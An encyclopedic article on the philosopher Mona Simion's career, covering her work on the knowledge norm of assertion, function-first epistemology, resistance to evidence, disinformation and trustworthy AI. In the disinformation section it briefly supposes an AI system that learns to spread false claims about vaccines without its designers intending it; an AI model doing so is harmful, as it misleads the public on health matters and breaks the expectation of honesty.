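# Mona Simion: career and work, from the theory of assertion to the epistemology of AI

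## Education, first posts and the work on assertion, 2012 to 2021

Mona Simion is a philosopher who studies knowledge, testimony, trust and disinformation. Since 2026 she has been Professor of Philosophy at the University of Oxford and Michael Cohen Fellow of Exeter College. She also co-founded the COGITO Epistemology Research Centre at the University of Glasgow and is its Honorary Director.

Her main field is epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies knowledge, evidence and justified belief, but she began with other topics as a student. She took a BA (2012) and an MA (2013) in philosophy at KU Leuven in Belgium, both summa cum laude. The curriculum vitae on Academia Europaea's page *Mona Simion* lists her two dissertations there. The first was about choosing rationally, without probabilities, behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the thought experiment in which people pick principles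 of justice without knowing who they will be. The second was about whether value orderings are transitive, that is, whether A must be better than C if A is better than B and B is better than C. She received her PhD from the University of St Andrews in 2016, with Jessica Brown, Patrick Greenough and Timothy Williamson on the committee. The curriculum vitae gives the thesis title as "Assertion: The Context Shiftiness Dilemma". The copy that St Andrews holds, under the name Simionescu, has "sensitivity" in place of "shiftiness" and lists Christoph Kelp, later her regular co-author, among the advisors.

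In 2016 she also had funding for nine months at the University of California, in Riverside and Irvine, where one of her two sponsors was Peter Graham, a philosopher who works on functions. In 2017 she held a postdoctoral fellowship at ConceptLab in Oslo, a group working on conceptual engineering (the assessment and improvement of concepts). Later that year she took up a permanent lectureship at Cardiff, and in 2018, according to the dates on the University of Oxford's page *Mona Simion*, she moved to Glasgow as Lecturer in Philosophy and Deputy Director of COGITO. In *Research Projects*, Simion groups the California and Oslo funding with a Mind Association fellowship under the heading "Epistemic Norms and Epistemic Functions". The idea that norms come from functions recurs throughout both books she published in 2021.

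### Knowledge first, and the problem of stakes

For decades philosophers tried to define knowledge as true belief plus something else, but they kept finding counterexamples. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson took these failures as a sign that no such definition exists. He proposed knowledge-first epistemology, which takes knowledge as basic and uses it to explain justification, evidence and other notions. Its claims are loosely related, and a philosopher can accept some without the rest.

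The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes assertion as the speech act "we use to make claims about the way things are". The knowledge norm of assertion is the rule that one should assert something only if one knows it. Its defenders point to how people talk. "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true together. "You don't know that!" is a fair challenge to someone who has just told you something, and the speaker cannot simply dismiss it. Simion's dissertation defended a stronger, two-way version of the norm, on which knowledge is necessary for proper assertion and, as far as epistemic standards go, also sufficient.

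Whether an assertion seems proper can depend on the stakes, even when the speaker's evidence stays the same. Ganson's review of *Shifty Speech and Independent Thought* (2023) introduces this problem of Simion's with the standard example, a pair of cases by the philosopher Keith DeRose. Keith drives past his bank on a Friday afternoon, meaning to deposit a pay cheque, and sees long queues. He remembers finding the bank open on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the low-stakes version, little depends on when he deposits the money, and he can properly say, "The bank will be open tomorrow." In the high-stakes version, a large and important cheque will bounce unless he makes the deposit before Monday. His memory is just as good, but the same statement now seems improper, and he ought to check first.

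Put together with the two-way norm, the example yields an argument:

1. Keith may properly assert that the bank will be open when the stakes are low, and may not when they are high.
2. A speaker may properly assert something if and only if he knows it.
3. So Keith knows that the bank will be open in the low-stakes case and does not know it in the high-stakes case.
4. His evidence is the same in both, and so are the bank's opening hours. Only the cost of a mistake differs, so knowledge (or the correct use of the word "know") varies with the cost of a mistake.

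That conclusion contradicts classical invariantism, the view that whether someone knows something does not depend on practical stakes. DeRose, a contextualist, welcomed a conclusion of this kind. He holds that the standards for "knows" are stricter or looser depending on the conversation in which someone uses the word. In *How to Link Assertion and Knowledge Without Going Contextualist*, Leite reduces DeRose's reasoning to one conditional. If the standards for warranted assertion are the same as the standards for "I know that P" to be true, then whenever the standards for assertion vary with context, the standards for knowledge claims do too. Other philosophers accept "pragmatic encroachment", the view that the stakes bear on knowledge itself and not just on the word.

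A classical invariantist can block the argument by giving up the second premise, so that the standard for proper assertion rises with the stakes while the standard for knowledge does not change. Jessica Brown, one of Simion's supervisors, had argued that some high-stakes settings call for more than knowledge. The dilemma in the dissertation's title is therefore to accept a shifting standard for knowledge or give up the knowledge norm. Replacing knowledge with another fixed requirement, such as justified belief, does not help. In *The Context Shiftiness Dilemma Generalized*, the opening chapter of *Shifty Speech and Independent Thought*, Simion argues that the same pressure threatens every context-invariant norm of assertion and extends to other speech acts that put forward a claim.

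### The answer in *Shifty Speech and Independent Thought*

Simion replies that the first premise conflates being improper overall with being *epistemically* improper. Any action can be right by one standard and wrong by another. For example, it would be impermissible to say something that would set off millions of deaths, however much evidence the speaker had, but nobody would conclude that the speaker lacked evidence. When Keith's flat statement strikes us as improper, we are judging it all things considered, and this intuition does not establish that the statement is epistemically improper, as the argument requires.

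The confusion is easy to make because some practical norms mention knowledge or evidence. Simion distinguishes epistemic norms from norms that merely have epistemic content. McKenna illustrates the difference with artillery in *What is Good Thinking?* (2024), a critical study of the book. It may be a good rule to fire the cannon if and only if one knows that the enemy is in range. That rule mentions knowledge, but it is a rule of gunnery, and we can't learn what knowledge is from our judgments about when to fire. Keith's case is similar. He knows in both versions that the bank will be open, so he meets the norm of assertion in both. In the high-stakes version he also has a prudential requirement to make sure before relying on the point or letting someone else rely on it. That requirement raises the amount of evidence he needs, so failing to meet it looks like an epistemic failure.

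Simion had used the same strategy earlier against two objections to the claim that knowledge is enough for assertion. In Simion (2015), *Assertion: Knowledge Is Enough*, she replied to Brown that the demand for more than knowledge in high-stakes cases comes "from further norms stepping in and raising the bar". She also answered Jennifer Lackey, who had argued that a speaker can know something and still have the wrong *kind* of support for asserting it.

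Before Simion, Leite had accused DeRose of equivocating here, and proposed that practical and conversational considerations affect how far the occasion calls for keeping to the rule of assertion. Turri offers a different solution in *Invariantism and Speech Act Contextualism*. He holds the standard for knowledge fixed and keeps the knowledge account of assertion, but lets the speech act vary. The sentence "the bank will be open" may be a plain assertion when little is at stake and something closer to a guarantee when a lot is, and guarantees have a stricter standard. This fits the feeling that Keith would be vouching for something in the second case. Its drawback is that Keith must be doing two different things with the same words. Simion needs only the assumption, which hardly anyone denies, that prudence applies to speech as it does to other actions.

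Still, the distinction shows only that the knowledge norm and classical invariantism *can* both be true. McKenna also objects to the method. The usual argument for the knowledge norm rests on intuitions about which assertions sound wrong, and it assumes that we can tell epistemic wrongness from other kinds. Suppose a gunman orders you to say "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining" or be shot. Saying it is the right thing to do, all things considered, but we can easily hear that something is epistemically wrong with it. If our intuitions can make that distinction, it is unclear why we should distrust them in the bank case.

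A passage of Simion's that McKenna quotes contains the start of an answer. She says there that intuitions are hard to sort "especially when the requirements are in conflict". The everyday evidence for the norm mostly comes from cases without such conflict. But the answer is incomplete, because the gunman case does involve a conflict. McKenna regards the point as a sign that the argument is messier than Simion allows, not as fatal to it. The University of Glasgow's page *Professor Mona Simion* lists a 2025 note by her on McKenna's book, *Non-Ideal Epistemology*, but no reply to his critique of her book.

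McKenna's other main objection concerns the book's larger aim, to show that good thinking is independent of practical considerations. In later chapters Simion extends her account beyond plain assertion. On her account, conjecture is in one respect more demanding than assertion, because to conjecture properly one must know that one has some warrant for the claim, though not enough to believe it. A small child can properly assert things but may be unable to meet that condition. Moral claims have a second requirement besides knowledge. Someone who says that eating meat is wrong must also give an explanation suited to the context, because the function of moral assertion is to produce understanding. McKenna objects that which explanation is suitable depends on the interests and purposes of the people talking, so the norm itself includes practical considerations. He adds that assertions among scientists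 or philosophers seem to need explanations too, which would make the exception a large one. This does not revive DeRose's argument, since Keith's knowledge is unaffected, but it does challenge the claim that the epistemic domain as a whole is independent of practical life.

### What assertion is for

If several theories can accommodate the bank cases, a defender of the knowledge norm has to give an independent reason for believing it. Simion's reason, which she had already given in her dissertation, is that the norm follows from the purpose of assertion. She takes her notion of purpose from the philosophy of biology.

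A thing's etiological function is what things of its kind did in the past that brought benefits and so helps explain why they still exist. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept our ancestors alive, which helps explain why there are hearts today. The thumping noise hearts make is not a function, because it brought no benefit and plays no part in that explanation. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood but fails to perform it, so a function provides a standard for whether a thing is working properly. In Simion and Kelp (2023), *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a heart malfunctions when it does not work in the way that reliably gets blood pumped in normal conditions, for instance when it beats at an abnormal rate.

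Simion and Kelp apply the same test to social practices and artefacts, and they sort functions by the kind of benefit involved. An espresso that the customer spills on the way out of the shop has fulfilled its economic function but not its culinary one. For assertion, they ask which *epistemic* benefit explains why people keep telling each other things. Graham and the philosopher Ruth Millikan had answered that it is true belief in hearers. In *Sharing Knowledge* (2021), Kelp and Simion accept most of this reasoning but strengthen the answer from true belief to knowledge. On their account, past assertions gave hearers knowledge that benefited them, and this benefit helps explain why the practice survives.

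Kelp and Simion use this function to derive two norms that earlier writers had tended not to separate. The first is for *good* assertion. An assertion is epistemically good if and only if it is disposed to produce knowledge of what it states in hearers when it works normally and conditions are normal. The second is the familiar knowledge norm, which governs *permissible* assertion. An assertion can meet one norm and violate the other, so Kelp and Simion need to explain how the second norm derives from the first.

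Kelp and Simion's explanation starts from three facts about assertion: it matters that assertions succeed reliably, some ways of producing them are more reliable than others, and speakers dislike criticism. Given these facts, it makes sense to have a rule that keeps assertion reliable, backed by the threat of criticism. The rule should be that speakers assert only what they know, because hearers can rarely get knowledge from a speaker who has none. A teacher who correctly recites a lesson without believing it may leave pupils knowing something the teacher does not, but Kelp and Simion consider such cases rare.

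This defence differs from Williamson's. He held that the knowledge norm is part of what makes a practice assertion, as a rule of chess helps to make a game chess. Kelp and Simion ask why assertion should have such a rule, and they are not satisfied with the answers given by philosophers who start from the rule.

Reviewers have taken the argument seriously. Greco's review of *Sharing Knowledge* (2023) calls the book excellent. The most searching response is a critical notice, Ichikawa (2024), *Prescriptive and Evaluative Norms of Assertion*, whose author finds the central ideas plausible but doubts that they single out the knowledge norm. Ichikawa writes the reliability of assertion as a ratio:

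reliability = (assertions that give hearers knowledge of what they state) ÷ (all assertions)

Suppose people make 100 assertions and 60 of them succeed. If 20 of the 40 failures come from speakers who did not know that what they said was true, and those speakers had obeyed the knowledge norm and kept quiet, the success rate would rise from 60 per cent to 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. This is Kelp and Simion's case for the norm. Now suppose that another 10 failures consist of telling people what they already know. A rule against doing that would raise the rate again, to 60 out of 70, or about 86 per cent. Ichikawa points out that the case for this second rule is if anything stronger, since telling people what they already know never gives them knowledge, whereas an ignorant speaker occasionally succeeds. Rules that require people to speak up when they know something their audience does not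 would also help, so on this reasoning the knowledge norm is one of many useful rules.

Ichikawa similarly objects that assertion has many functions by the three-part test, since it has also spread true beliefs, built social ties and settled questions, and the benefits of these effects help explain why we still assert things. Kelp and Simion concede in a footnote that they simply assume knowledge is assertion's only epistemic function.

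Simion's later work partly drops that assumption. In *Knowledge-First Epistemology*, Simion (2025) builds the whole epistemic domain around one central function, generating knowledge. She holds that when a thing has several functions of the same type, its norms come from the main one, which determines what counts as a good example of the thing. A blunt knife may serve well as a museum exhibit, but that doesn't make it a good knife. And since whatever is known is true, listing true belief as a separate function alongside knowledge would be like saying that the heart has the function of pumping blood and also the function of pumping. She makes this argument about inquiry in general, and it extends naturally to Graham and Millikan's view of assertion. It does not affect the rule against stale news, which serves the function Simion favours.

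McKenna also questions the premise that knowledge is easy to come by, which *Shifty Speech and Independent Thought* uses to explain why assertions normally work through speakers who know what they assert. He grants that the premise is plausible for simple perceptual matters, like whether there is a computer on the desk, but doubts it for politics, social science or knowledge of other people, where many true beliefs may fall short of knowledge. If he is right, an account modelled on reports of plain fact may not extend to the disputed subjects on which people most need to rely on one another.

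### The partnership with Christoph Kelp

The claim that knowledge is easy to get goes back to the beginnings of Simion's collaboration with Kelp, a philosopher at Glasgow and a co-founder of COGITO. According to the list that Academia Europaea publishes, their first joint papers were "The Tertiary Value Problem and the Superiority of Knowledge" and, with Harmen Ghijsen, "Norms of Belief", both from 2016, the year of her doctorate. "Commodious Knowledge" and "Criticism and Blame in Action and Assertion" followed in 2017. These early papers laid much of the groundwork for the books. Simion later argues that knowledge is the goal of inquiry because practices tend to aim at the most valuable thing they can realistically achieve. "The Tertiary Value Problem and the Superiority of Knowledge" addresses the value of knowledge, and "Commodious Knowledge" addresses how achievable it is.

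Since then the two have written together on testimony, disagreement about art, the beliefs of groups, gender terms, the nature of information, and trustworthiness, including that of AI systems. They have also shared grants, including one from industry for a project on well-being. Exeter College (2026) announced their latest joint book, *Knowledge and Conceptual Engineering*, in May 2026. Simion had published on conceptual engineering since her Oslo year, and the pair's 2020 paper "Conceptual Innovation, Function First" also dealt with it.

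They usually work "function first". They ask what a practice or a kind of thing has done in the past that would explain why it still exists, treat that as its function, and use the function to work out how the thing ought to behave. For an epistemic practice, the function they look for is producing knowledge. One attraction of the method is that it relies little on claims about what goes on in anyone's mind. Telling people things has the function of giving them knowledge whether or not a particular speaker cares about informing anybody, and a speaker who passes on guesses as fact is misusing the practice even with the best intentions.

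## COGITO and KnowledgeLab: testimony, evidence and disinformation, 2018 to 2025

Simion, Kelp and J. Adam Carter founded COGITO in 2018, the year Simion came to Glasgow. Its members are the university's epistemologists and their doctoral students. According to the University of Glasgow's *About Cogito*, the centre aims to promote new work in contemporary analytic epistemology. It organises international conferences and a speaker series, and hosts visiting researchers. Simion was at first its Deputy Director. Accounts differ on whether she became director in 2021 or 2022, and the curriculum vitae on Academia Europaea's site lists her as "Director" in one place and "Co-Director" in another. She still held the post in June 2025, when Daily Nous reported in *Simion from Glasgow to Oxford* (2025) that she had accepted a chair at Oxford.

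In February 2021, while still a lecturer, Simion won that year's Young Epistemologist Prize for her paper "Resistance to Evidence and the Duty to Believe". The University of Glasgow called the prize the most prestigious in epistemology worldwide (*UofG lecturer wins prestigious philosophy prize*, 2021). She became Professor of Philosophy later that year. Two chapters of her book *Resistance to Evidence* (2024) draw on the winning paper.

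The book came out of KnowledgeLab, a project on social epistemology, which is the study of how dealings with others, such as testimony, disagreement and the media, affect what we know. KnowledgeLab began in 2021 with a Starting Grant of about €1.5 million from the European Research Council (ERC). The University of Glasgow's staff page lists it as a five-year project ending in 2026, but Simion's own project page now lists the end date as 2027. She has managed a team of two professorial fellows, three postdoctoral researchers, a doctoral student and a research assistant.

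### Two starting points that KnowledgeLab rejects

The project began with an objection to individualism, Simion's name for the method that starts from the individual and asks what that person's epistemic responsibilities are in social settings. *A new methodology for social epistemological issues*, a page in the European Commission's research database CORDIS, argues that this method is too demanding to be empirically plausible, because individuals would have to do most of the work of telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. Someone who asks a stranger the way to the station can hardly check the stranger's record first, yet we normally think she can learn the way by asking.

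"Socialism", which has nothing to do with politics here, explains justified belief by starting with what the social environment must be like for individuals to acquire it. How much checking a person has to do then depends on the prevailing social norms. The project's objection is that this is too permissive, since it allows behaviour that is socially accepted but epistemically irresponsible. In an example from *Resistance to Evidence*, Anna, an expert on the geography of Glasgow, tells George that Glasgow Central is to the right, but George does not believe her because he thinks women are not to be trusted. If everyone around George thought the same, he would be following the local norms while ignoring an excellent source.

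KnowledgeLab instead studies how we should deal with one another in order to generate knowledge. Simion and Kelp had already derived rules for speakers from the function of assertion. The project uses the same function to derive what hearers, people who disagree and groups ought to do. On the project's account, each side in a disagreement should try to move closer to knowledge. Groups are also epistemic agents on this account, meaning that a group can itself know, understand or be justified, and is more than a tool for its members.

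### When a hearer may believe, and when a hearer must

Philosophers of testimony disagree about how much a hearer needs before believing a speaker. Reductionists require positive evidence that the speaker is reliable, such as a good track record. Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is a reason not to. Simion takes the anti-reductionist side, and argues in *Testimonial contractarianism* that anti-reductionists must explain why the right to believe is so easy to acquire when people are free to lie.

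CORDIS's *Knowledge-First Social Epistemology*, the project's report for the period to June 2025, states two conditions:

1. A hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if the hearer is in an environment where the norm "assert only if you know" governs testimony, and has no independent reason to distrust the speaker.
2. A hearer has a duty to believe what a speaker says if and only if the testimony puts the hearer in a position to know it.

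The first condition answers the difficulty about lying, because speakers who lie break a rule that a hearer may presume they are keeping. The account also borrows from each of the rejected approaches, since one half concerns the environment and the other concerns the individual's own reasons. Much depends on what it takes for a norm to "govern" an environment. On an anonymous forum where most people ignore the rule, it is hard to say whether the rule is in force and widely broken or not in force at all.

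The two conditions can give different results. Suppose a plausible stranger lies to you about the last train. You are permitted to believe him, because the norm is in force and you have no reason to distrust him, but you have no duty to believe him, because nobody can be in a position to know something false.

Simion's main example of a breach of the duty is Neda, who is anxious about accepting what scientists say. Whenever recognised and reliable experts say that vaccines are safe, she suspends judgement and thinks, "Well, scientists sometimes get it wrong! I'll do my own research." The first condition permits Neda to believe the experts. Her remark that scientists make mistakes is true of every source and gives her no particular reason to distrust these ones. The second condition requires her to believe them, since they know that vaccines are safe and, by telling her, put her in a position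 to know it too. Simion therefore counts Neda's caution as an epistemic failure, even though it resembles a virtue.

Simion then changes the case so that Neda lives among people she has always found reliable, nearly all of whom tell her that vaccines are unsafe. They are wrong this time, but their misleading testimony is still evidence, and she ought to lower her confidence in what the experts say. It may not be strong enough to outweigh expert testimony altogether, so her rejection is only partly justified. Simion calls this *justified evidence rejection* and keeps the term *resistance to evidence* for cases like the original one.

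A person can also have good grounds to doubt the source. Simion cites research by Josephine Adekola and colleagues on vaccine hesitancy in Black and Caribbean communities in the UK, which traced distrust of the vaccines to distrust of the National Health Service and of medical science. Simion argues that this distrust has some basis in experience, since companies have seldom tested new medicines on Black subjects before selling them. She and Adekola also developed a documentary, *Scotland, African Voices*, to encourage vaccination in these communities and draw attention to such obstacles to it. A survey that only counted people who doubt vaccines would group both Nedas with these communities, although they have made different mistakes or none.

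### Evidence that one fails to take up

In the nineteenth century W. K. Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. *Resistance to Evidence* asks whether it is also wrong not to believe something when the evidence is sufficient. In one of its cases, a detective finds the butler's gloves covered in blood, his fingerprints on the murder weapon and his written confession, but cannot bring himself to believe that the butler, a friend, is guilty. In another, a woman looks straight at a table and forms no belief that it is there. Both people fail, for different reasons, to take up excellent evidence that is easily available to them.

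Standard theories of evidence have trouble saying what is wrong here. If your evidence consists of how things seem to you, then someone to whom the facts never seem a certain way has no evidence to ignore. Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what that person knows has a similar result, because a resistant thinker does not come to know the relevant facts in the first place. Simion, otherwise an ally of Williamson's, therefore moves evidence out of the head. She defines it as follows:

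*e* is evidence for *p* for a subject S if and only if S is in a position to know *e*, and P(*p* | *e*) > P(*p*)

Here P is probability given S's total evidence, so the second part means that *e* makes *p* more probable for S. The account relies mainly on the first part to explain resistance to evidence. S is in a position to know a fact if S has a knowledge-generating capacity that could easily take it up *in thinkers of S's type*. S can therefore be in a position to know a fact that people with the same kind of mind could easily notice, even if laziness or prejudice keeps S from noticing it.

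Simion limits this in three ways, so we do not have to notice everything. Some facts are too hard for a given type of thinker to process. A car in the driveway is evidence for an adult, but not for a three-year-old, that the owner is at home. There may also be too many facts to take in at once, as at the edge of the visual field. Other facts are in places where nobody would expect to find them. We ought to read the newspaper on the table in front of us, but we need not read a letter under the doormat.

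Simion explains why failing to take up evidence is wrong by comparing the mind to the lungs. A heart works properly as long as it pumps at the normal rate, even in a vat of orange juice. Lungs, however, have to take in the right thing, so they are malfunctioning if they fail to absorb oxygen when there is plenty around. Simion holds that a belief-forming capacity likewise malfunctions if it could easily take up sufficient evidence for *p* but produces no belief that *p*.

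This makes justification more demanding than most epistemologists suppose. They treat it as a permission to believe, whereas Simion argues that it is an obligation. Suppose two equally reliable people give you different times for a train. You would be wrong to ignore the second person, so counter-evidence imposes an obligation. But the first person's word still carries some weight against the second's, and a permission cannot weigh against an obligation. Supporting evidence must therefore impose an obligation too. The obligation is only epistemic, and practical considerations can override it when the information does not matter to us.

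The book's duty to believe does not quite match the one in KnowledgeLab's report. The book says that you ought to believe *p* if you have sufficient evidence for it and nothing you are in a position to know defeats that evidence. The plausible liar seems to give you such evidence, so by that rule you ought to believe his lie, but under the report's second condition you have no such duty. The two rules cannot both be right as stated, though Simion could limit one of them.

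In *Knowledge-First Epistemology: A Defence* (2025), Simion derives the norms for belief, assertion, action and reasoning from the function of generating knowledge. A belief is justified, for instance, if it comes from a properly working capacity whose function is to generate knowledge. Suspending judgement cannot amount to knowledge, so it has to serve that function indirectly, much as a heart scan contributes to a cure but does not itself cure the patient. Simion defends only this normative core of the knowledge-first programme, which one can accept without accepting Williamson's further claim that knowledge is a mental state.

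### Flores's objections

Reviewers welcomed Simion's 2024 book, *Resistance to Evidence*. Saint-Croix (2025), in a review of the same title, calls it a timely answer to the temptation to dismiss conspiracy theorists as irrational or dull. Carolina Flores, in *Resistance to Evidence, by Mona Simion*, judges it outstanding and thinks every theory of knowledge should now allow for failures to take in evidence, but she questions the book's foundations.

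Flores first asks why we should think the mind's function is to generate knowledge, rather than to generate knowledge *when it is useful* and comforting falsehoods otherwise. Some psychologists and philosophers argue that people's beliefs protect them from despair or win them social rewards. If such beliefs helped our ancestors, the etiological test would seem to give the mind a mixed function.

CORDIS's list of KnowledgeLab's publications includes no reply to Flores, but the book has material for one. Simion sorts functions by the type of benefit, so comforting beliefs could give the mind a second, non-epistemic function without affecting the epistemic one. Flores anticipates this answer and finds it hard to reconcile with the etiological theory, which she takes to ground functions in survival. Simion's version is broader, since she lets aesthetic benefits, for example, ground aesthetic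 functions. But she still appeals to survival when she explains why knowledge helped to preserve our cognitive systems, citing predators and food. To repair Simion's account, Flores suggests that the mind may include capacities for generating knowledge that other parts of it sometimes block. Simion would then have to accept a kind of internal interference that she rejects in the book, though Flores thinks she could do so without giving up anything central.

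Flores also doubts that biology can give epistemic norms their authority. Simion concedes that functions and the norms that come with them are easy to find, since even the mafia has norms of efficient killing. She thinks epistemic norms have more force because doing well epistemically generally helps us survive. Flores replies that the function of the uterus is to nourish a fetus, but this puts no woman under any pressure to become pregnant. The example is effective because the function is real and valuable to the species, yet the individual has no obligation to fulfill it. Flores would base the authority of epistemic norms on our shared need for reliable informants, a social explanation that would suit a project in social epistemology rather well.

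The last objection concerns what people do with evidence once they have taken it in. Someone who dislikes a study may read it closely, look for reasons to distrust its authors and think up other explanations of the data. The comparison with lungs starved of oxygen does not fit this person, who has taken in the evidence. Simion's theory still covers the case at least partly, because her definition of malfunction includes a capacity that takes up evidence but fails to produce the belief. But if some of the alternative explanations are good, the study supports its conclusion less strongly than before. Simion has not yet said when such a reader is resisting evidence rather than weighing it.

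### Disinformation that contains no falsehood

In the last chapter of *Resistance to Evidence*, Simion defines disinformation as ignorance-generating content, meaning content that, when communicated in a given context, is disposed to generate or increase ignorance there under normal conditions. Her definition drops both requirements of the usual one, that the content be false and that someone spread it in order to mislead.

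Simion (2024), in *Informing the political priorities of the next European Commission*, gives the example "There is disagreement about climate change in the scientific community". This is strictly true, because a few outliers disagree. But listeners assume that nobody would mention a trivial amount of disagreement, so they take the speaker to mean that scientists are seriously divided. Suspending judgement would be reasonable if they were, so the audience loses knowledge by reasoning sensibly from a true sentence.

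On Simion's account, disinformation does not have to be intentional. In another of her cases, a trusted village journalist who is too easily impressed by any scientific dissent sincerely reports on local television that scientists disagree about the climate and about vaccines. The villagers then hesitate to believe the experts. Simion also imagines an AI system that learns to spread false claims about vaccines, although its designers never meant it to.

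Simion gives a more exact test for a particular audience A. A signal *r* carries disinformation about *p* for A if and only if *p* is true and P(*p* | *r*) < P(*p*), where P is now probability given A's evidence. Suppose a villager's evidence makes it 95 per cent probable that vaccines are safe, and the broadcast lowers this to 75 per cent. Since vaccines are safe, the broadcast is disinformation for this villager. The same broadcast may not change the probability for a virologist who already knows exactly how few dissenters there are, in which case it is not disinformation for her.

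The test may count too much as disinformation. Suppose you know that Mary dislikes rain, and I tell you truthfully that it is raining. I have made it less probable for you that she is out walking, so if she is out walking anyway, I have disinformed you. Simion accepts this result. She says that it would be odd to *accuse* me of disinforming you, because Mary's walk was not under discussion, but that the accusation would strictly speaking be true. Accepting the result preserves the definition but makes it less useful, because if a great deal of honest conversation is disinformation, a regulator needs another test to pick out the part that calls for action.

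Other philosophers have added to the account or tried to replace it. Abath (2025), in *What's Going On?*, adopts it and adds that disinformation often exploits an existing lack of understanding. People who do not know how a government aid agency works, for example, are easy to mislead with false stories about it. *Information hazards as activity and content* (2025) criticises definitions based on ignorance, harm or misleading people, and proposes an alternative. Rambod, Samadi and Eslami (2026) combine Simion's definition with Don Fallis's, on which disinformation has the function of misleading people.

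### Detection and policy

A fact-checker who compared the sentence about climate scientists with the facts would pass it. Catching it would require working out what a particular audience will take the sentence to imply and what that audience already has reason to believe. Most existing software does not attempt this. PHEME, a project to detect rumours on social networks, classed content as disinformation only if it was untrue and spread with malicious intent, and the Hoaxy platform was built to track "false or inaccurate information".

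In 2024 Simion won a £10,000 innovation prize for "DisinfoCheck: First Steps Towards Building a Disinformation-Tracking AI". Academia Europaea lists Glasgow City Region, the Scottish Funding Council and the Glasgow School of Art among the funders. The title and the sum suggest that the prize was meant to fund early development of an idea. Such a tool would be hard to build, because on Simion's theory the same post can be disinformation for one reader and harmless to another. The software would therefore need to model its readers' evidence as well as the text.

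On 13 December 2024 Simion submitted evidence from KnowledgeLab to the European Commission, which had asked ERC researchers for advice on democracy policy. She and Kelp had sent a paper on similar themes to the UK Parliament in 2022. Simion told the Commission that fact-checkers cannot give adequate protection, and that plain falsehoods are the least effective and least dangerous kind of disinformation because ordinary people detect them most easily. Her other example of disinformation without a false assertion was to ask people whether they are certain that a vaccine is safe, given that scientists can be wrong, which is very close to what the first Neda tells herself.

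In the submission, Simion recommends different remedies for rational and irrational rejection of expert testimony. Where people reject it rationally, because misleading evidence surrounds them, governments should increase the amount of reliable evidence, send it through sources that the community already trusts, and have those sources vouch for the experts. For irrational resistance, she recommends training in cognitive flexibility, which is meant to make people more open to evidence against their beliefs. Flores had doubts about both remedies in her review. She argued that more evidence will not change the minds of people who meet it defensively, and that a flexible thinker may become better at explaining it away.

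The choice between the remedies depends on how common each kind of rejection is. Simion told the Commission that KnowledgeLab's results "show that irrational resistance to evidence is rare". In the book she is more careful. She says only that justified rejection is likely to be more common, because a species with our practical successes must be good at responding to evidence, and she leaves the actual numbers to empirical research: "It is not my ambition to settle this question from the armchair". Researchers can use her distinction to decide what to count, but the general success of the species cannot establish how many people who doubt vaccines today are like the second Neda. The submission ends with advice on AI, in which Simion again uses functions to say what would make an AI system trustworthy.

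## An account of trustworthy AI and its critics, 2020 to 2025

Simion's account of trustworthy AI began as an account of trust between people. In 2020 she and J. Adam Carter wrote a survey article for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, which distinguishes trust from mere reliance. If a shelf gives way under a vase, the owner may be disappointed but, on the usual view, has no reason to feel betrayed, whereas feeling betrayed is fitting when a friend breaks a promise. Most philosophers therefore take trust to be reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what that is.

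In the article, Carter and Simion also consider what makes a person trustworthy. They discuss a sexist employer who treats his female employees well only because he fears legal sanctions, and report a proposal by Kelp and Simion that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. On this view, the employer is obliged both to treat his employees well and not to be sexist, and he meets only the first obligation. He can therefore be trusted to treat them well, but not to do so for the right reason. Motives matter to trustworthiness only when a particular obligation includes them.

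The three philosophers also worked together on "A Virtue Epistemology of Trust", a project that the Leverhulme Trust funded from 2020 to 2023. Carter led it, with Kelp and Simion as co-investigators, and Simion gives the grant as £254,871. The University of Glasgow's *PhD Studentship (Philosophy – Epistemology)* (2020), an advertisement for a doctoral place on the project, lists among its main questions what traits make someone good at trusting and how those traits relate to the ones that make a person trustworthy. The advertisement mentions fake news and falling public trust in online media, but not AI.

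### Trustworthiness as a disposition

Kelp and Simion (2023), in *What is trustworthiness?*, developed the proposal into a full theory. Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023), in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, restate the part of it that concerns particular tasks:

1. Someone is *maximally trustworthy* to do a thing if and only if they have a maximally strong disposition to fulfil their obligations to do it.
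2. Their *degree* of trustworthiness to do it is higher the closer they come to that maximum.
3. It is true to call them trustworthy to do it, in a given conversation, if and only if they come close enough to the maximum to pass a threshold that the context sets.

The strength of a disposition depends on how likely the person is to do what they are obliged to do when conditions are suitable. In Simion and Willard-Kyle's example, George generally does the dishes when he should, but not during the Eurovision final or when he is about to finish a book. Ann skips them only for Eurovision. Suppose Ann does the dishes 97 out of every 100 times she should, and George 90. If they are teenagers at home and the threshold for trustworthiness is 80, both are trustworthy. If they work in a restaurant kitchen and the threshold is 95, only Ann is.

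The obligations need not be moral. A professional thief can be trustworthy about delivering stolen goods under a contract. However, a person with no obligation to do something cannot be trustworthy or untrustworthy about it in any interesting sense.

We also call people trustworthy in a role, as in "Ann is a trustworthy physician." The context first determines which tasks are relevant, such as diagnosing and prescribing, and then how strong her disposition must be across them. Which tasks count depends partly on who is speaking, so Ann's patients may have different tasks in mind than the hospital's managers do.

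### Lists, goodwill and commitments

Simion and Kelp applied the theory to AI in March 2023, in a paper that became the centre of a symposium in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy*. They start with the lists of desirable features that governments and companies publish. The European Commission's expert group, for example, lists seven requirements, including transparency, accountability, and technical robustness and safety. Simion and Kelp object that such a list does not explain why its items belong there. Without an explanation, we cannot tell whether the list describes trustworthiness itself or only the most familiar trustworthy systems, and it may mislead us about unfamiliar ones. It is also unclear how the listed features would distinguish a trustworthy system from a merely reliable one.

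Philosophers had proposed several ways to make that separation. Annette Baier held that a trustworthy person keeps commitments out of goodwill towards whoever is trusting them, while Nancy Potter treated trustworthiness as a virtue of character. Simion and Kelp think both accounts are modelled too closely on human beings. They argue that a self-driving car can be trustworthy or untrustworthy even if it has neither a will nor a character. This argument assumes that "trustworthy" means the same for cars as for people, which anyone who thinks a "trustworthy" car is just a reliable one would reject.

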